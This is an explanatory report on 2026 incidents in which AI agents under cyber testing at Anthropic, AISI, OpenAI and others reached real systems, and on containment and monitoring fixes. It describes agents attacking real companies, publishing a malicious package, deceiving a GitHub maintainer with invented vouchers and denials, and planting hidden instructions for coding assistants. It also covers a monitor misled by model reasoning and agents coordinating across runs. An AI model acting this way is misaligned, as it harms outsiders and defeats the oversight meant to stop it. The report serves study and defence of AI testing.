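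The evidence for the scale of the attack and the agents' behavior is fairly strong, because outsiders examined most of the records and Hugging Face saw the intrusion from its own side. OpenAI is the only source for the June 27 decision, the training rewards and the safeguard tests. It had little reason to invent the first two, which reflect badly on it. The safeguard tests deserve more caution because they suggest that its products are safe, and nobody outside OpenAI has repeated them.

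## Which layers failed in the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute tests?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. On July 24, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Four days later, AISI found that agents in one of its tests were targeting real people. In both cases, the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers but kept the models' safety training.

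| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Safety training | On | On |
| Instructions | A simulation without internet access; no limits on where to search | Some networks in scope, some systems out of scope; no rules for using the internet |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Monitoring | No live monitoring of the logs | General security monitoring, but nothing built to watch the test |
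| How the incidents came to light | A search of old transcripts | An alert about unusual traffic |

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for several AI developers, built the environment for Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests. Because the two companies misunderstood each other, the environment had internet access, and neither of them knew. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

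Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude misbehaves when it gets online. A better estimate would count only the runs that had an open path to the internet, and there were probably far fewer of those.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

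The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had made its task impossible by accidentally cutting off its own target. The model tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Both the harness and the containment failed in this incident.

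### Three models and the signs that their targets were real

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In each run it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In all, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to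 get into its database.

The third model, an internal Anthropic research model, lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognized that the company was real, and it stopped.

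In July, Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, saw different evidence and had different reasons for leaving the exercise. Two of the three incidents were also single runs, so a model could look better or worse because of one chance choice.

The research model seems to have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have a 50 percent chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

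Anthropic also showed several models the same transcripts, cut off just before a harmful step, and sampled one more turn. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue Mythos 5's attack every time, Opus 4.7's about half the time, and the research model's almost never. Someone who tested it on only one transcript could have ranked it among the safest or the least safe of the models. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

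### OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular

An OpenAI model, which OpenAI does not name, attacked a real website in the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told the model it had no internet access, and that the fictional target again happened to share its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them on the site. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Claude found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" on the site it attacked, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

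Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration at Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Google later confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. According to Google, as quoted by Willison (2026), Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

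A mistake in one contractor's environment exposed outside organizations to models from at least three companies, so developers that test their models separately can still share a point of failure.

### AISI's test

UK AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.

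The prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not specify what they could do on the internet or forbid them from trying to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits. That mistake can't fully explain why agents went beyond the limits, because agents in other runs did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

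In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the code and invented people to vouch for it. It also messaged real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When a GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the malicious part with a new version and claimed to have fixed a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

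The last layer of defense was the project's maintainer, who was outside the test and refused the change. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI's own alert came on July 28, three days after the activity began. It concerned data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If the agent had attacked the same people without using Tor, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. After the alert, the team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and staff ended every run within an hour.

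### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have been of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
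| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 0.16 |

The runs weren't independent. If they had been, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2 percent of the time. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. One of Sol's two actions involved a GitHub access token that another company's model had left in public. The other was to expose a server containing attack code to the internet, although the setup didn't work.

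Suppose one agent finds a way past the limits and leaves instructions, and three later agents follow them. The tester will count four bad runs, but only the first is evidence of how likely the model is to get past the limits unaided. The order of the runs also matters, because a model that goes last will find the most of what earlier runs left behind. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The 21 percent therefore fairly describes what happened in this test, but it is a weak estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in a fresh one.

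AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems in virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out. The open internet still connected the agents to one another, much as the package server did at OpenAI.

### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline, so they could "arguably reasonably" conclude that everything they reached was part of a simulation. This is a serious argument because capture-the-flag exercises often contain realistic companies and the prompt was false.

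By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its alignment assessment concludes that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic now thinks its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written. It also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

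The AISI case also weakens the July explanation, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and Mythos 5 still treated real people as invented characters.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to a training decision. Some early training tasks rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 because it doubted their quality and its employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it added a wider range of such tasks to the training of a partly trained copy of Mythos 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Safety training was active in these tests, but weaker than Anthropic could have made it.

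Some observers put more weight on the setup. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) object to the word "misalignment" because it keeps attention on the developer and its model rather than the other parties whose defenses also failed. They also distinguish evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted.

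The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and they also would not have happened if the models had stopped. When safeguards overlap, asking what would have changed if one layer had been different is more useful than choosing one to blame.

### What the reruns isolate

Anthropic investigated this by rerunning its models from partway through the incidents with one thing changed. Another Claude model often simulated the outside world so that the reruns could not harm anyone.

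| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often |
| A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 90% |
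| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 40% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Acted against the site in 23%, instead of 69% |
| A working way to abandon the task, without penalty | Research model | Gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

The first row separates what Mythos 5 said from what it did. Weakening its mistaken belief did not weaken the attack, which suggests that the belief wasn't driving the attack. The notice worked on Opus 4.7 because that model already knew the company was real but had assumed it had permission.

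The last four rows change what the model reads or can do, but not its training. They suggest that clear limits and a working exit would have prevented much of the harm. They also show that such instructions can quickly lose their effect. Mythos 5 usually obeyed the reminder when it was the last thing it had read, but after three turns of its own activity it disobeyed more often than not.

AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the malicious code change and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

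After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every rerun, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would cause real harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

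Surprisingly, one plain statement stopped the original attack in Anthropic's reruns, while 16 additions failed in AISI's. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output that the model had just read, while AISI put its additions in a summary and let the model work for up to 50 more turns. The additions may have lost their influence over those turns, given how quickly the reminder of the task's limits wore off.

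Both sets of reruns start from a history in which the model was already heading toward an attack, so they can't show how often an attack would begin. To test that, both organizations built new simulated exercises that start without the incident's history.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic's exercise) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI's exercise) |
|---|---|---|
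| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The percentages are not comparable across columns, because the columns count different things and Anthropic's exercise used an AI auditor that tried to draw out bad behavior. In both columns, Mythos 5 did far worse than the other Claude models. AISI also tested OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

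The improvement in the newer Claude models is harder to interpret because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. Opus 5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The low attack rates of those two models might therefore rise if an attack became easier.

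Neither organization is a neutral judge, because Anthropic trained the models in its incidents, AISI designed the test that went wrong, and the two shared their findings. METR plans to review both sets of incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and by November AISI was sharing its transcripts. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, the worst case, so anyone can check its interpretation.

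### Did Mythos 5 believe that it was in a simulation?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated. This claim could have been an honest mistake, the result of reasoning biased toward finishing the task, or a deliberately false excuse.

Mythos 5's handling of the evidence in the PyPI incident is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognize signs of a real system, but the task it was working on changed how it interpreted them.

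Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer in AISI's incident was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. It also sometimes argued that a clock showing 2026 proved the world was fake, although 2026 was the correct year.

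As the PyPI attack went on, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact less often, although the evidence did not weaken. It did so in up to about 88 percent of its answers shortly after it committed to uploading the package. This had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

There is less evidence that the model was deliberately making an excuse. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words sometimes suggested that it registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic considers their results inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

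The middle explanation therefore fits best, and Järviniemi and colleagues also favor it, calling it "motivated reasoning". Training may have encouraged the habit, because many training tasks take place in simulated websites and applications, where a model is right to assume it is in a simulation. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Anthropic did not find that training made this more common, and it has not identified a definite root cause.

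These incidents give testers a good reason to count a harmful action even when the model first wrote "this is only a simulation", because the models wrote the same thing when it was false. Models can make this mistake in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal traffic.

### Would the product's safeguards have blocked the attacks?

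Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior. In September, it tested that claim by running several layers on the records of the first three incidents.

| Layer | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked at the start | Blocked at the start | Blocked at the start |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 55% of actions denied | 66% denied | 7% denied |
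| Monitor that reads records afterward | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% | Flagged, after the model wrote about the harm |

The classifiers support the claim only in a narrow sense. They flagged the instructions, which described an attack, before the model had done anything. As at OpenAI, turning them on would have blocked the test. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. They were detecting hacking in general, which the models had been told to do.

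The result also doesn't cover every product. Anthropic used the classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which all came out after the first incidents in April. Vetted users of Mythos 5 get the model without its cyber classifiers, so this layer wouldn't have blocked anything for them.

Auto mode is a closer test of whether a safeguard can stop an agent that has gone too far, because it checks each action before the action runs. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. In a few reruns that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Auto mode let most of the research model's attack through because it looked so much like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block the intended parts of such exercises.

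The monitor did worst on the most serious incident, where it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken written reasoning that the targets were simulated and the activity was therefore allowed. It flagged 1 percent of the actions when it saw this reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results. Because the model's mistakes can spread to the monitor in this way, a developer that relies on both safety training and such a monitor can't treat them as independent, and should also run the monitor without the reasoning.

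## How can tests with reduced safeguards be kept away from real systems?

When testers switch off the layers that suppress a model's dangerous abilities, they rely mostly on containment to prevent harm. In a hacking test, containment consists of software, network rules and passwords, which are the kinds of things the model is trying to break. Containment is therefore less reliable for stronger models, and testers don't know how strong a model is until they have run the test.

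Repeating a test raises the risk that a model will reach real systems. Anthropic points out that cyber tests push models to be persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The company also admitted that before its incidents it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

### Hazards of a stripped-down test

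The most serious hazard is harm to outsiders, which can spread beyond the main victim. OpenAI found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also taken over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a hosting company, and used it as a base. The agents stored credentials and attack files in someone else's account at another company.

Credentials can leak in both directions. The agents collected outsiders' passwords and copied a signing key for OpenAI's own package server to an external site.

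Contact between runs lets one agent's discoveries help the next. On July 19, agents using a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used these to regain administrator control of the package server.

Incomplete isolation can also make a test's score misleading. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test of the open-weight model Kimi by Frontier Security, an American testing firm. The firm had blocked most of the web, but a rule meant for software maintenance left GitHub reachable. Kimi downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key, so its score on that task shows only that it could find the answers.

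The last hazard arises when developers also use the test environments for training. A model that cheats successfully earns a reward, so the habit can carry over into a product and cause harm after the test ends. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack third parties, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree.

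### Which layers can stay on?

Testers can switch off the layers that would distort the score and keep the ones that limit the model's reach or only detect what it does. When deciding which to keep, they can ask whether an honest solution to the task would ever trigger the layer. In a hacking test, almost every honest solution would trigger a classifier that blocks attack code, but none would trigger a firewall around the test network, provided that the task can be solved inside it.

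| Layer | Effect on a hacking score | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Block the assigned attacks | Off |
| Refusal training | Hides ability behind refusals | Reduced, or a helpful-only model |
| System prompt | Scope limits cost little; general caution may lower the score | Keep the scope limits |
| Tool permissions | Lower the score if the task needs a missing tool | Only the tools the task needs |
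| Network barriers | None, if the task is solvable offline | On |
| Separate credentials for each run | None | On |
| Monitor that alerts staff or ends the run | None, until it ends a run | On |
| Human response | None, until somebody stops a run | On |

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real systems, both companies were missing layers from the lower half of this table or had weak versions of them. Adding or strengthening those layers would have reduced the tests' accuracy little or not at all.

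### A monitor that doesn't answer for the model

A product safeguard often returns an error message or a refusal, which gives an agent under test new information and may lead it to try another route. The score then partly reflects how the agent responds to the safeguard. Testers can avoid this by sending a copy of the agent's actions and reasoning to a monitor that returns nothing to the agent. The monitor can still alert a person or end the run.

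Anthropic has a new classifier for its internal tests. Roughly, when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The agent gets no further turns, so the block can't influence what it does next.

Testers can calculate how much such a monitor could have changed the score. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent captures the flag 600 times, the monitor ends 12 runs early, and the other 388 fail. Without the monitor, the agent would have captured between 600 and 612 flags, for a score between 60 and 61.2 percent. If the 12 runs ended because the agent was attacking something out of scope, 60 percent probably better reflects what the test was meant to measure.

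This calculation assumes that the monitor doesn't affect the other 988 runs. Its checks might use up the agent's time limit, which testers can prevent by pausing the clock during each check. The agent might also behave differently because it knows about the monitor, as Astra did when testers told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. To look for such effects, testers can alternate runs with and without the monitor in a sealed copy of the test. This comparison is much less precise, because with 1,000 runs of each kind and a score near 60 percent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points.

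Training needs a different design because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behavior. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The first control is to deny network access by default. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. The testers must also verify the setup before every evaluation. The incidents at Irregular strongly support this control, because the models there didn't have to break out of anything.

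Some tests need a few outside services. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for all traffic to them. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. The Kimi test shows that such a list can be weak, because one broad site can hold almost anything. Supporting services need the same attention. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused further training runs of that model.

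The second control is to use independent barriers. If a single barrier fails in 1 run out of 1,000, at least one escape in 10,000 runs is almost certain. Adding a second barrier that fails equally often but independently lowers the chance to about 1 percent. This calculation assumes that failures are random, but a flaw in a real barrier remains until somebody repairs it, and agents that can communicate need to find it only once. The two barriers should therefore use different software and credentials, and neither should trust a service that the agent can reach.

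OpenAI now puts its high-risk tests behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster. It then used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. These results are a reason not to treat any single barrier as secure.

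Anthropic asks its partners to test the sandbox before each evaluation. The model under test examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A model that deliberately hides its success would defeat this check, so the second sandbox matters more than the instructions.

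The third control is separate credentials for each run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. OpenAI's experience suggests that separate credentials aren't enough to keep runs apart. Within days of losing their shared credential, its agents built a new message board, because they could still write to shared storage. The American agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If testers had destroyed the storage after each run, the agents on July 19 would have found no old keys in it.

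### Giving the agent a task it can finish

Some controls make the agent less likely to leave the test environment. Anthropic asks testers to list the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt, and to phrase the limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false and could lead the model to treat everything it reaches as simulated.

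Scope instructions have the best experimental support of these controls, because Anthropic and AISI reran parts of their incidents with and without such instructions. Clear limits had large effects in both sets of reruns, but a reminder stopped working within a few turns, and an explicit order not to attack did not stop every attack. Even rare lapses matter in a test with thousands of runs. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards.

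Testers should also prove that each task is solvable, which they can do by running a stored solution through the intended route in the same environment the agent will use. At OpenAI, tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the agents' message board. This is a correlation, but Anthropic's research model also gave up reliably once it had a working way to abandon its task. Testers also need to end a run if its target goes down, because two of Anthropic's four incidents began after the model had lost its target.

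Under this rule, testers can still use many of the hardest problems, those that no person or model has solved, by planting the flaw themselves so that they know a solution exists. These problems are useful for measuring very strong models.

Invented names need checking too. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional company shares a name with a real one. It missed the domain that several developers' models later attacked, because the domain was not widely known. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run, since people register new domains all the time. Testers can also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no public site can use it, but a model may recognize it as a sign of an exercise. A shared name does no harm on a properly sealed network, so this check is mainly a backup.

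### Noticing an escape and stopping it

Live monitoring is difficult in a hacking test because most of what the agent is supposed to do looks like an attack. Irregular says existing monitors and most classifiers flag legitimate parts of its tests. Its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Suppose a monitor catches every escape but also flags 1 percent of ordinary runs. In 10,000 runs with one escape, staff would have to find that escape among about 100 false alarms.

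The monitor works better if it is given the scope of the exercise, as Anthropic now requires. A simple rule that flags all traffic to addresses outside the test network can also catch a great deal, since such traffic is out of scope whatever it contains. It would probably have flagged the attacks on real websites at Irregular, where the addresses of the intended targets were known in advance. The rule works less well when the agent has permission to use the internet.

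Better containment doesn't remove the need to detect a loss of control. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect such a loss has not kept up.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop a run, and a quick way to do it. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's failure on June 27, when staff correctly diagnosed an alert but let the run continue. OpenAI's new targets allow up to 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools to halt all runs of a given type at once. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the shutdown procedure in advance.

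The final control is to tell the people affected. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until July 20, although Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The American agencies recommend a channel for outsiders to report such incidents to the developer, which might have helped the companies make the connection sooner. Notice can also limit the damage afterward. In UK AISI's case, the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users they had contacted.

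### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

All three organizations paused some of their tests and added layers, but they chose different ways to stop a run.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Blocked ExploitGym and stopped using the research model | Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Paused its highest-risk cyber tests |
| Internet | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled cache where needed | None by default; exceptions discussed with each tester | Staff must justify each decision to allow it |
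| Monitoring | Reads reasoning and actions in training and tests | Classifier watches for escapes and unexpected access | Monitors built to watch each test live |
| Stopping a run | Staff, within an hour of detection | Automatic, with an alert to staff | Monitor can flag or block actions |
| Task design | More alignment testing of unreleased models | Solvable tasks, with limits worded as instructions | Checks that the intended route works |

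Anthropic's approach is faster, but a false alarm ends a legitimate run. This usually matters little in a test, because the tester can start another run. OpenAI's approach gives staff more room for judgment, which they used badly in June.

There is little public evidence yet on how well the changes work. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several faulty sandbox configurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported at the start of October that AISI, which had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could resume most of its testing.

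Checking repairs carefully before restarting may matter as much as the repairs themselves. OpenAI rebuilt the server after discovering the takeover in early July but, as Green points out, did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents used that flaw on July 19 to reach more of OpenAI's systems. The American agencies treat verifying containment as a separate step before resuming.

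Shared standards for outside testers are still developing. OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and Irregular announced a white paper on running cyber tests safely. AISI already had sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting the sandbox to each test's design. It also used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber tests, the ones in which agents had instructions to attack.

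### Should agents have live internet access?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. One of its scenarios asks whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database, starting with research on the company. A model without internet access might fail at a step that a criminal would find easy. The developer could then release it with too few safeguards, which would put the public at risk. AISI allowed internet access partly for the same reason.

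The main objection is that the risk falls on a few people who never agreed to take part and can't refuse, while the benefit of better information is shared widely. The maintainer in AISI's incident had to defend a real project against a government test nobody had told them about. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

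Live access also has drawbacks for accuracy. The internet contains answer keys and material left by earlier agents, and it changes from day to day, so two models tested a week apart may face different tests. Comparisons with human attackers may also be unfair. A human tester would presumably stay within the law and leave strangers alone, so an agent that doesn't may score higher by doing things the human wasn't allowed to try.

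Testers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating reading from acting. An agent needs to read manuals and download tools, which was AISI's stated reason for allowing internet access, but testers can supply most of these in advance. Acting, such as creating accounts, sending messages or probing websites, affects other people. If a test needs a live target, an organization can volunteer its systems, as companies do when they hire people to attack them, and testers can limit the agent's network access to that target.

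The objection therefore seems stronger as a general rule, with room for exceptions. Anthropic will consider internet access for a test of an unreleased model if the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

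### Can a copy of the internet replace the real one?

OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" for training and testing its frontier models. Testers building an offline environment can save copies of real pages and software, or have another AI model simulate the responses of websites and people. Saved copies are accurate but include only what testers thought to save, so the tested model may reach a dead end that a real attacker wouldn't. A simulation can answer any request, but its answers may be wrong. For example, a simulated software maintainer might accept malicious code that a real one would reject, which would make the tested model look more dangerous than it is.

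Testers can estimate how much a copy of the internet lowers a model's score by running harmless tasks, such as finding and installing an unfamiliar program, on both the copy and the live internet. If a model completes 70 percent of them with the live internet and 66 percent with the copy, the copy probably lowers its score by a few points on similar work. The estimate wouldn't cover tasks that depend on deceiving people, which testers can't safely try on the live internet.

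Models may also recognize that the system is a copy. This matters more in propensity tests than in capability tests, where the agent is told to attack and usually has a reason to try its best. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognized the test. A simulation alone can't easily settle this, and repeating the attack on real people is not an option.

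A model that spends much of its training in a simulated internet may also learn to assume that the real one is simulated, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made. Testers can reduce the danger by telling the agent to stop and report if it finds signs of a live system, and by marking the test as failed if it notices such signs and continues. But instructions and scoring only influence the model, and AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

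## What must developers say about the conditions of a test?

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to explain how they assess severe risks. They don't require developers to publish which layers of defense were on during the test behind each score, so readers depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

### The argument for reporting both results

In March 2025, four researchers at FAR.AI proposed that developers report safety tests from both before and after they apply safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the "pre-mitigation" version of a model as one that refuses nothing (a helpful-only model). The "post-mitigation" version has the safeguards that users encounter.

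Their main reason is that neither result is enough to decide on a release. They combine the two like this:

| | Product reliably refuses | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind an API, if the developer protects the weights | Not safe to release in any form yet |

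If a developer reports only that its product reliably refuses, readers can't tell which row applies. Yet someone who stole the weights would gain far more in the situation described in the second row.

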